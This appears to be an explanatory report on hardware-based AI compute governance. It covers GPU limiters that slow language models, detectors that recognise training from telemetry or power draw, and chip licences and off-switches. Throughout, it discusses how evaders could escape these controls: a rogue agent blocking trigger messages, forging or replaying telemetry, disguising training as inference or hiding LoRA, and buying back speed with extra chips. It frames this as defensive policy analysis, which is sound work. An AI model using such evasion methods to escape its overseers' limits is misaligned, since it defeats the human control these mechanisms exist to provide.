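Ma and Forzani call their limiters selective because they slow language models more than other software. They tested this on six programs from CUDA Samples, NVIDIA's published collection of example code. The six cover scientific computing, graphics and conversion between data formats. Each of the three L2 limiters slowed all six programs much less than it slowed the language-model computation.

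The shared-memory limiter had one exception, a program called FDTD3d, which slowed down along with prefill. FDTD3d repeatedly updates every point in a three-dimensional grid from the values of its neighbours, as many physics simulations do, and keeps those values in shared memory.

The test supports limiting memory rather than switching off cores, which slowed nearly all the programs, but six example programs are a small sample. The team ran them with their default settings, and example programs often work on small amounts of data. A program whose data fit into 5 MB would not slow down with a smaller L2 cache, but a full-size weather model might. The six also included no other kinds of AI. An image classifier or a protein-structure predictor also depends on large matrix multiplications, so the limiters might slow it as much as they slow a chatbot.

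When several programs share the chip, the L2 limiters affect the whole cache, regardless of which program sent a request. If a suspicious language model and a harmless one ran side by side, both would slow down. Ma and Forzani point out that the shared-memory limiter could act on only some cores, which would help a cloud company that knew which cores the suspicious model was using. This limiter also puts almost no extra load on the memory system, so programs on the other cores could run normally. Closing L2 ways, by contrast, creates extra main-memory traffic that interferes with those programs.

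The limiters can't separate dangerous uses of a language model from harmless ones, because each limiter acts on a bottleneck and a model has the same bottlenecks whether it is translating a letter or planning an attack. The selectivity that Ma and Forzani measured reduces collateral slowdown only for people who are not running language models. Harmless users of language models depend on the detector to avoid being slowed. If it raised a false alarm about a hospital's chatbot, the chatbot would become five times slower even if the circuit worked perfectly.

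The team also did not simulate training, the workload that most of the compute thresholds concern. The forward and backward passes resemble prefill, so the three limiters that slow prefill should slow them too. The effect on a complete training run is harder to predict because the run also includes the weight update and the exchange of gradients between chips. The weight update reuses little data, so a smaller L2 cache would probably have little effect on it. A government would need to test the 80 per cent figure on training before using it to plan a limit.

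### Could software get around the limit?

Ma and Forzani argue that an AI agent could not change the limiters' setting even if it controlled the whole host computer, because the limiters have no interface that software can reach. The agent might notice that it was running slowly and rewrite its programs to suit the reduced chip. Ma and Forzani expect this to gain little, because the code they tested already divides its work into pieces that suit the hardware and spreads them evenly over the cores. When the limiters restrict one part of the chip, the rest has to wait for it, and better software cannot make that part faster.

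This is a reasonable argument, but the team did not test it. The simulated programs came from a library written for normal chips, and nobody tried to tune them for a smaller or slower cache. Nvidia's mining limiter gives some reason for caution, because miners' software recovered 70 per cent of full speed within a few months without removing the limiter. The comparison is imperfect, since that limiter had to recognise mining and miners could look for gaps in the detection. A fixed hardware limit has no such gaps, but a careful test would still give skilled programmers a throttled chip and measure how much speed they could recover.

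Ma and Forzani would count it as a success if the agent switched to a smaller model to regain speed. How much this improves safety depends on whether the smaller model can still cause the same harm.

The argument also depends on nobody altering the chip's circuits. That assumption is plausible for an agent that has escaped its operators' control and for most criminals, but weaker for a state with a chip laboratory, especially one that needs to alter only a few hundred chips.

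An attacker may not need to tamper with the limiter, because a chip that runs at full speed until it receives a trigger message will not slow down if that message is blocked. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an agent or its accomplice might try to intercept or block the message. A cryptographic check stops the attacker from forging messages but does not ensure that real ones reach the chip. A chip that slows down unless it regularly receives permission avoids this weakness.

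The limit would also apply only to new chips. Ansari considers hardware enforcement still largely theoretical, and quotes a warning that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace older ones. Until then, anyone could avoid the limit by using chips made without it.

### Buying back speed with more chips

An owner who can't remove the limit may be able to make up for it with extra hardware. At 20 per cent of normal speed, five throttled chips do the work of one normal chip, so a company that served its users with 1,000 chips would need 5,000. If the limiters slowed training as much as they slowed prefill, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 160,000 H100s instead of 32,000.

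This is expensive but possible for a rich company or a state. It is much harder for a rogue agent, which would have to break into other computers or persuade someone to give it more chips. The limiter therefore works better against the adversary Ma and Forzani have in mind than against an owner who plans ahead.

More chips restore the total output but do not speed up a single conversation in the same way, because each token has to wait for the one before. Suppose an agent normally writes 50 tokens per second and needs 100,000 sequential tokens to complete a task. The task takes 33 minutes at normal speed and 2 hours and 47 minutes at a fifth of that speed. With five throttled chips, the owner can run five such tasks side by side and produce 50 tokens per second in total, but each task still takes 2 hours and 47 minutes.

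The owner can speed up one conversation by splitting the model across several chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights for every token. But the chips then have to exchange results within every layer, which also takes time. *LIMINAL* (2025) lists this synchronisation as one of the four hardware factors that determine decode speed, along with bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes a trade-off for operators between the speed of a single chain of tokens and the cost of each token.

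A rough calculation shows why this trade becomes worse under a throttle. Reading the 26 GB of weights in LLaMA 2-13B takes 12.8 milliseconds on one A100 and 1.6 milliseconds on eight. If the eight chips exchange results twice in each of the model's 40 layers, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, this adds 0.8 milliseconds, for a total of 2.4 milliseconds per token. If a limiter makes the reading five times slower, the same eight chips need 8.8 milliseconds per token.

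An A100 server usually holds eight GPUs, so a larger group has to use the slower network between servers. The number of throttled chips needed to get back to 2.4 milliseconds depends heavily on how long each exchange takes in that larger group:

| Time per exchange | Total exchange time per token | Throttled chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 0.8 milliseconds | 40 |
| 20 microseconds | 1.6 milliseconds | About 80 |
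| 30 microseconds | 2.4 milliseconds | No number is enough |

The exchange times are assumptions, and the calculation ignores attention. In the best case the owner needs five times as many chips, the same as for total output. If the exchanges take twice as long, the owner needs ten times as many. If they take three times as long, they use up all the available time, and the owner cannot restore the original speed. The delay limiter might also slow the exchanges, since their data pass through the L2 cache too.

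The limit on a single conversation is less useful when an attacker can divide the work. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had run at a fifth of its speed, about 3,500 agents could have produced the same total output, provided they had enough chips and the work could be split between them.

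## Recognising training from telemetry and power draw

Even a limiter that takes effect within microseconds is useful only once someone knows which chip to slow. Because most compute thresholds concern training, researchers working on detection have mostly tried to determine whether a chip is training a model. In 2026 several teams measured how often a detector catches training, how often it mistakes legitimate non-training work for training, and how much speed an evader loses by disguising training.

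### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings that every recent NVIDIA GPU already reports, and a monitoring program collects them once a second. They cover power draw, temperature, memory use, PCIe traffic, and the utilisation and clock speed of the cores and memory. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip.

WAVE (2026), a system by Xu and colleagues, tells kinds of inference apart by reading more detailed counters, 24 in all, through a debugging tool. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it is right 87 to 93 per cent of the time but adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Its accuracy can't be compared with theirs because WAVE does not try to separate training from inference.

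To collect examples, Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU two generations newer than the A100. They trained a model in 867 of the runs and disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 either did other work, such as physics simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining, or left the chip idle.

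A reading from a single moment is weak evidence of training. Of 286 set-ups that did no training, 101 had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training, and some prefill matched training almost exactly. The detector therefore uses changes in the readings over time. It splits the record into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 numbers ("features") from each. Most are simple statistics, such as the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each type of reading. Others measure repeating patterns, such as how closely the power draw matches that of 5 or 10 seconds earlier. A few track how memory use grows and when it levels off.

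A random forest classifies each window from its features. It consists of 400 decision trees, built from labelled examples, that vote on the classification. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power draw varies by more than a certain amount. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence. The first identifies machine-learning workloads, and the second identifies which of those are training. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, so someone disguising training gains little by copying the levels typical of inference.

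On runs it had not seen, the forest was 98.2 per cent accurate. It caught 98.9 per cent of the windows that contained training and raised a false alarm on 3.06 per cent of the others. Accuracy was still 98.15 per cent with windows of only 5 seconds.

A regulator would also need the detector to work on chips for which it has few examples. When Rahman and Tajdari built the forest from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified at least 99.4 per cent of undisguised work correctly. Forests built from a single GPU model did worse. Those built from one data-centre chip were over 90 per cent accurate on another, but those built from a consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on a data-centre chip. A regulator can avoid this by collecting examples from many models. However, all nine models came from NVIDIA, so the method may not work on Google's or Huawei's chips.

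### Five rounds against evaders

Rahman and Tajdari then played both sides for five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, tried them on the current forest and rebuilt the forest with examples of the new disguises. They ended up with 20 families of disguise:

| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the previous forest | Caught by a rebuilt forest with no examples of that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
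| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the forest | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once trained on examples of a disguise, the forest detected it every time. The last column is a better guide to real use, because a serious evader would choose a disguise that the regulator has not seen. The forest detected unseen disguises 95.2 per cent of the time on average, or 92.2 per cent if the average includes the two families designed with knowledge of the forest.

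These averages overstate how well the detector would work against an evader, who would pick the most effective disguise. Against the hardest family, the forest detected only 42.6 per cent of windows. That family hid low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that developers do not use to train large models from scratch. LoRA changes few parameters and so leaves a faint trace.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. Their results support this best for training on several chips, where the traffic between chips gives a detector more evidence. But the same researchers designed both the disguises and the defence, and the defender always moved last. None of their evaders wrote low-level code for the chip, and the largest test used eight chips in one server. The honest workloads also did not include a server answering many users at once, which is the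 main job of many data-centre chips.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 chips, 100 of which are secretly used for training. At the rates above, the forest would flag about 99 of those 100, but also 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 303 chips. About three in four flagged chips would therefore be false positives.

In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, 97.4 per cent of flags were correct, because more than half of the runs were training. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common secret training is:

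share of correct flags = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of chips that train in secret, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. For 10,000 chips, the formula gives:

| Chips training in secret | Caught | Honest chips flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

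The harm from a wrong flag depends on the response to it. If an inspector visits every flagged chip, the regulator pays for 402 visits to find 99 offenders. If the flag triggers a limiter that cuts a chip's speed by 80 per cent, honest owners lose computing power equivalent to about 242 chips, while secret trainers lose the equivalent of 79. The honest owners' loss is only 2.4 per cent of the fleet's capacity, but work on each flagged chip takes five times as long.

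False alarms do more damage when chips doing legitimate work run as a group, because one slowed chip can hold up all the others. If false alarms occur independently across chips, 22 per cent of legitimate groups of eight contain at least one flagged chip, rising to 86 per cent for groups of 64.

The random forest estimates the probability that a workload is training, and its operator chooses how high that probability must be before the workload is flagged. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers.

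### Whether repeated readings help

The 303 false alarms come from a single 30-second window, and a chip produces 2,880 such windows a day. If the windows were independent, half of the honest chips would have a false alarm within 12 minutes and 98 per cent within an hour, so a throttle that reacted to every flag would soon slow almost all of them.

A better rule combines windows. If the detector flagged a chip only when at least three out of ten windows looked suspicious, and errors were independent across windows, it would flag about 29 of the 9,900 honest chips instead of 303. It would still catch almost all ordinary training, and 87 per cent of training that used the hardest disguise.

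Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A chip often runs the same program for hours, and a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the worst case, all the false alarms come from the same 303 chips, and longer monitoring would not clear them. A false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent is consistent with both fully independent errors and this worst case.

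*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a detector that looks for the repeating pattern of AI training in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. Chips in a large training run draw less power while exchanging gradients than while computing, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The detector follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

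To combine the windows of a day, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows. This gives a number p, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. They convert it into a weight of evidence:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The test multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical honest window has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71, so honest work tends to shrink it. A window more suspicious than all 5,000 honest ones multiplies it by 35, and two of those at the start are enough for an alarm. If honest windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

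Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, and only large changes in the amount of work per training step hid many windows from the detector. The strongest version hid up to 73 per cent of them, but it was much less effective over time. The combined test caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent, the evidence was not growing, so watching for longer would not have helped.

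Repeated readings thus help expose a disguised training run, as long as it looks suspicious more often than honest work does. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers that only do prefill, or that process inference in bulk, may have a rhythm like that of training. If so, repeated readings would make an honest data centre of this kind look more suspicious over time. The false-alarm rates they report come from a simulated inference workload whose power swings they chose themselves, so an inspector would need to measure real data centres before relying on those rates.

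### Readings that an owner can forge

A cloud company can trust the telemetry it collects on its tenants, but an inspector receives an owner's readings through software that the owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an owner could invent the numbers, or record a permitted job and replay its readings while training. Improving the classifier would not help, because the readings it received would not come from the training run.

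Rahman and Tajdari assume that this problem can be solved and list the requirements. The monitor would have to read the counters by a route that the owner's software cannot alter. The chip would have to sign each report and include a fresh number from the inspector, so that an old report could not pass as a new one. The chip would also have to check the monitoring program whenever the program starts, or the owner could install a version that labels everything as inference. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant routes of this kind do not yet exist.

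One way around the problem is to test the chip, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) do in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They assume that neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. Another test times access to a large block of random data to check whether it is still in the chip's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model on the same chip, the puzzle took longer to solve, and a larger model delayed it more.

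This method does not depend on honest telemetry, but a delay shows only that something is using the chip, not whether it is a training run or a chatbot. Some of the puzzles also use a lot of power. Monfared and colleagues present the results as rough indicators of use rather than proof.

Another solution is to measure the chip from outside. Rahman and Tajdari found an early sign that this could work by putting an ordinary smart plug on one of their desktop computers. During honest machine-learning and scientific work, the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts. Some of the disguises kept the main processor so busy that this rose to between 180 and 230 watts. The GPU's own readings did not include the extra power.

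### Listening to the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200. The probe took ten million readings a second, compared with one a second for the telemetry. They made 930 five-second recordings of honestly labelled work, covering inference and three kinds of training on 17 language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been 55 per cent accurate.

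The clearest sign of training was the memory-bound weight update at the end of each step, when much of the chip is idle and the current dips briefly. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. A much slower and presumably cheaper meter might therefore be good enough.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods. A forest with examples of the other three methods caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the four. The exception, as in the telemetry study, was LoRA hidden among inference, which the forest caught 48 to 88 per cent of the time. (Gargiulo and Kulp credit Rahman and Tajdari's forest with an average of 98.2 per cent on unseen disguises. That figure is its accuracy on all the data, and the average was 92.2 per cent.)

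The forest performed poorly because it summarises all five seconds, and the hidden update took up about 1 per cent of that time. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches for a single dip with the update's typical frequencies. With this rule, the detector caught at least 98 per cent of the recordings.

They tuned the rule so that it raised no new false alarms on the honest recordings used for tuning. On honest recordings kept out of the tuning, it increased the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the forest trained without disguised workloads, and by 2.5 points for the forest trained with them. In the example of 10,000 chips, an increase of 2.5 points would mean almost 250 more honest chips flagged.

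The owner can't forge these measurements in software, but to collect them the inspector has to open the servers, fit probes, protect the probes from tampering and probably keep staff on site. The evidence also comes from a single chip, and the inference recordings all resembled prefill, so they do not show how the detector would classify a chip that mostly runs decode.

### Checking work against a declaration

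Both forests need examples of training, and they do worst on disguises missing from those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this problem by checking whether the chip is doing what its owner said it would do. The inspector records the declared work, in this case prefill, decode and idling, and flags anything that looks different.

The method uses an isolation forest, which makes random cuts through the data until each five-second window is separated from the others. Unusual windows take fewer cuts to separate than windows that resemble many others. Kimpson sets the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work. A new window begins every second, and an alarm starts when three of the last five windows have crossed the threshold.

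On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference on an H200. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the burst began. In the others, the alarm came a median of 3.0 seconds after the burst began, so a limiter connected to this monitor could have slowed the longest bursts for almost their entire duration.

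In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. If each chip in a fleet of 10,000 raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour, or about 27,000 a day. To reduce that to one a day across the fleet, each chip would have to run for 27 years between false alarms.

This assumes that every chip behaves like Kimpson's and is idle about 95 per cent of the time. The one false alarm came while the chip was idle. The chip raised no alarm during declared decode, but it did only 28 minutes of that work, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip (the 95 per cent upper bound), or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 busy chips. Showing that those 10,000 chips would raise no more than one false alarm a day would take about 720,000 chip-hours of declared work without a false alarm, or 1,000 chips running for a month.

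Many short false alarms would overwhelm inspectors, but they might barely reduce a fleet's output if each triggered only an automatic slowdown that ended when the readings returned to normal. Suppose each of the 27,000 daily alarms cut one chip to a fifth of its speed for 10 seconds. The fleet would lose about 60 chip-hours out of 240,000, or 0.025 per cent. This advantage disappears if the slowdown lasts until a person has reviewed the case.

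The method depends on complete and uncorrupted recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every prefill window. When both prefill and idling were missing, it raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. These omissions are obvious from the false alarms, but a corrupted recording is more dangerous. If an owner trains while the inspector is recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7 per cent of the recordings that define normal work, the monitor missed ordinary fine-tuning completely, and no alarm revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training.

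Normal work also varies from day to day. A detector given reference recordings from a few minutes of decode on one day flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days, so inspectors would have to collect reference recordings over several days.

An alarm here means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared, scientific-style computing unrelated to AI. This suits an agreement under which owners must declare all their workloads, but it would be a poor trigger for a throttle in an ordinary cloud, where customers start new programs all day without having to declare them.

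Kimpson also tested forests built from Gargiulo and Kulp's data on the new recordings. The forest trained without disguised examples flagged only 2.4 per cent of declared prefill but missed one hidden training run completely. The forest trained with them caught that run but also flagged all of the prefill. The two studies used different measuring equipment, which may explain part of this difference. Still, the results suggest that training a detector on disguised examples can make it flag more honest work. The same effect might explain why Rahman and Tajdari's forest was 100 per cent accurate on undisguised runs in one test but had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent in another.

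Kimpson's perfect score calls for some caution. The hidden bursts alternated with inference and did not use the LoRA disguise that had defeated the earlier detectors. The evader did not adapt to the monitor. The model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip.

### What a disguise costs

Disguising a training run slows it down, even when the disguise works. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on four of their models and found that disguised training processed 28 to 69 per cent fewer tokens per second than ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model and the method. The run would therefore take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

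The disguise that worked best against the data-centre meter makes the model learn less from each example because the training steps are uneven, though it doesn't slow the chips. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model with and without the disguise and found that the disguised run needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. A related version needed 267 per cent more, and the combined test still detected it within six hours every time.

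Applied to the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 32,000 H100s, these costs would mean:

| Disguise | Cost to the evader | H100s needed | How often the detector caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest case on the supply cable | 28% of training speed | 44,500 | 100% of recordings |
| Most expensive case on the supply cable (hidden LoRA) | 69% of training speed | 104,000 | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |
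| Uneven steps, stronger disguise | 93% more compute | 62,000 | 87% of runs within a day |
| Uneven steps, weaker disguise | 267% more compute | 117,000 | 100% of runs within six hours |

The chip counts are extrapolations. Gargiulo and Kulp measured fine-tuning on a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues used a model with 30 million parameters, so the slowdown for a frontier model could be quite different. LoRA is also unsuitable for training such a model from scratch. If similar slowdowns do apply to frontier models, a detector throttles evaders even when it fails to catch them, because they have to work more slowly to stay hidden. Honest developers would be slowed only by false alarms. A state with 62,000 spare chips could make up for the slowdown.

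Detecting training also doesn't reveal how much of it there was, which matters for any rule that counts FLOP. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. Every operation costs energy, so total energy ought to limit total work. But on an A100 the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. An owner can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector believe that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. The largest amount that the meter cannot rule out is:

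β = min(s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ)

β is the hidden work as a fraction of everything the chip could do in the declared number format, and h is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses. The first term is the energy limit. More declared work gives more cover, at a rate s, and uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds b. The second term is the time limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time left over. γ is how much faster the chip runs in the format of the hidden work.

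If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, the A100 measurements give s = 2.14, b = 0.26 and γ = 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both terms equal 1.16. Power readings then cannot rule out hidden work with 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform if it ran only the declared format. A real schedule might not reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hid at least 0.41 on the same scale.

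The bound falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work. A data centre with 32,000 H100s running at peak speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the A100's bound also held for H100s, the meter could still miss 1.5 × 10^25 of those operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

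## Licences and off-switches built into the chip

Under a licensing scheme, the chip works only while it has a valid permit, and every permit expires. The authority can stop the chip by not issuing the next permit, so the scheme needs neither a detector nor a trigger. An owner or a rogue agent therefore gains nothing by blocking messages to the chip.

CNAS and RAND published versions of this idea in January 2024. Under the CNAS proposal, a government or an international regulator could issue the licences and cut off a developer's training by refusing to renew them, Knight (2024) reported in *Wired*. That April, Petrie (2024) proposed a minimal design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through a firmware update.

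### A licence for a set amount of use

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, the licence's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key that nobody else has. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them.

When the chip starts up, the firmware searches its memory for a licence and makes four checks. The chip number in the licence has to match the chip's own, and the licence number has to be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance has to be plausible, and the signature has to be valid for the file under the regulator's public key.

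If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware searches for another licence. If it finds none, the chip reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

The chip number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number stops the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip never has to be online, so the owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

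Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an A100 running at 1,410 MHz would use up in about eight days. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip is in use. They don't measure FLOP directly, but a chip can do only so many FLOP per cycle. At the 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second assumed earlier for an H100, a licence for 30 days covers:

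4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP

Ten thousand such licences cover about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 96,000 of them, whether the developer uses 32,000 chips for 90 days or 96,000 chips for 30. A regulator can therefore count the licences it has signed to estimate the most computation a developer could have done, without inspecting any chips. The estimate is rough, because a chip running at its full 16-bit peak could perform 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP under the same licence, and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

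An owner could also stockpile licences. If 10,000 chips each had twelve unused licences when the regulator stopped signing new ones, they could still perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over the following year. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue it new ones.

### What the chip needs

Petrie considers three security features essential. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It must also reject old versions, or an owner could go back to one without licensing, so it needs a counter that only goes up and records the oldest version it may accept. The third feature is memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite, to store the chip's identity and the numbers of used licences. Attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging would help, but Petrie ranks them lower.

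Petrie found public evidence of all three for one chip, Nvidia's H100. According to the product brief for one version, the H100 NVL, a security component checks the GPU's firmware before letting it start and provides rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, because rollback protection depends on it. Ansari adds that the H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and can produce attestation reports. It also has counters for FLOP, memory traffic and data sent over its links, but engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them a weak basis for metering a chip whose owner wants to cheat.

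Nobody has published how much secure memory the H100 has to spare. Petrie guesses that a typical chip has tens or hundreds of bits. If every licence permanently uses up one bit, 61 bits would cover five years of 30-day licences but only two months of daily ones. Restarts use up more bits, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off.

Rollback protection also doesn't help if the manufacturer signs a faulty version, because a chip will accept that version until the owner installs a newer one that raises the counter. An owner who benefits from the fault has no reason to do that, which is why miners kept Nvidia's driver 470.05.

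Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The job is simpler than building Nvidia's mining limiter because the chip doesn't have to recognise any workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel's scheme shows that a chipmaker can run such a system with paying customers, but it provides little evidence of how well the system would resist a determined smuggler. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends using firmware licensing alongside export controls, with the modest aim of reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

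### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check is a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks, called "security blocks", into each new accelerator. Each block would control a small but necessary part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. A chip with many of these parts disabled would produce wrong answers.

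Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip sends it to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a licence for that number alone. The block checks the signature, adds the licensed amount to its allowance and subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

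Each licence is tied to a fresh random number, so an old one cannot be reused and the block needs no permanent record of the licences it has used. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number matches an earlier one at about 10^-25, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each that renew twice a day for five years. Those assumptions give 3.65 × 10^12 licences, not the 36 × 10^12 in the paper, so the chance is ten times smaller. The block also holds no secret to extract, since its circuits contain only the public key.

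The blocks appear to need only a small share of a chip's transistors. A published circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, from which Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie did not build a chip, so the extra wiring and any delay on the paths that the blocks control remain uncertain. Ansari considers such off-switches technically plausible but says there is no working prototype, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls.

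Issuing the licences may be harder than fitting the blocks. Under Petrie's assumptions, the authority would have to sign 2 billion licences a day for a million chips, or about 23,000 every second. The firmware design with 30-day licences would need one signature every 2.6 seconds for the same number of chips.

Every renewal also sends data out of the data centre. A thousand nonces take up 16 kB, close to Petrie's estimate of 10 kB, and ten thousand take up 160 kB. These amounts are small, but Petrie expects owners of isolated data centres to worry about leaks. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so an owner could not easily confirm that the chip was sending only nonces.

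### What copies do to the cost of an attack

Someone who wants to unlock a chip by altering its circuits has to deal with all these blocks without ruining the parts beside them. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of freeing a chip with n blocks is:

P = q^n

If q is 99.9 per cent, an attacker would almost always free a chip that has one block. The chance falls to 37 per cent with 1,000 blocks and to 0.0045 per cent, or about one chip in 22,000, with 10,000 blocks.

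More alterations also take more time. If each took one minute, the 10,000 on a single chip would take a week. Altering the 320 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would then take one machine six years, and altering the 32,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP would take it about 600. The one-minute and 99.9 per cent figures are assumptions, but they show why Petrie aims to protect large numbers of chips, upwards of 10,000, rather than every one. The paper's main adversary is a secret billion-dollar project without state backing.

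How well this works depends on how many blocks the attacker has to defeat. Petrie writes in one place that it is every block and in another that it is the majority. An attacker with a 99.9 per cent success rate leaves about ten of 10,000 blocks locked. If the chip can still compute correctly without the parts those ten control, the attack has worked, and the formula greatly overstates the difficulty.

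The formula also fails if all the blocks share a flaw, because an attacker who found it could bypass them all. Petrie therefore suggests combining blocks that use different kinds of cryptography with blocks that use none and instead compare secret bits written into the chip before it leaves a trusted facility. Auditors would also have to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks. Ansari also notes that blocks scattered across a chip lack a single tamper-proof enclosure.

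### Permission that expires or an order to stop

Ma and Forzani's limiter acts on a signed command. A licensed chip stops for lack of one. The two fail in nearly opposite ways:

| What goes wrong | Chip that needs a licence | Chip that waits for a command |
|---|---|---|
| The chip loses its connection | It stops when its allowance runs out | It keeps running at full speed |
| The authority's servers fail | Chips stop if the outage outlasts their licences | Chips run normally, but nobody can slow them |
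| Someone forges a message without the key | The chip rejects the licence and uses up the one it has | The chip rejects the order and runs on |
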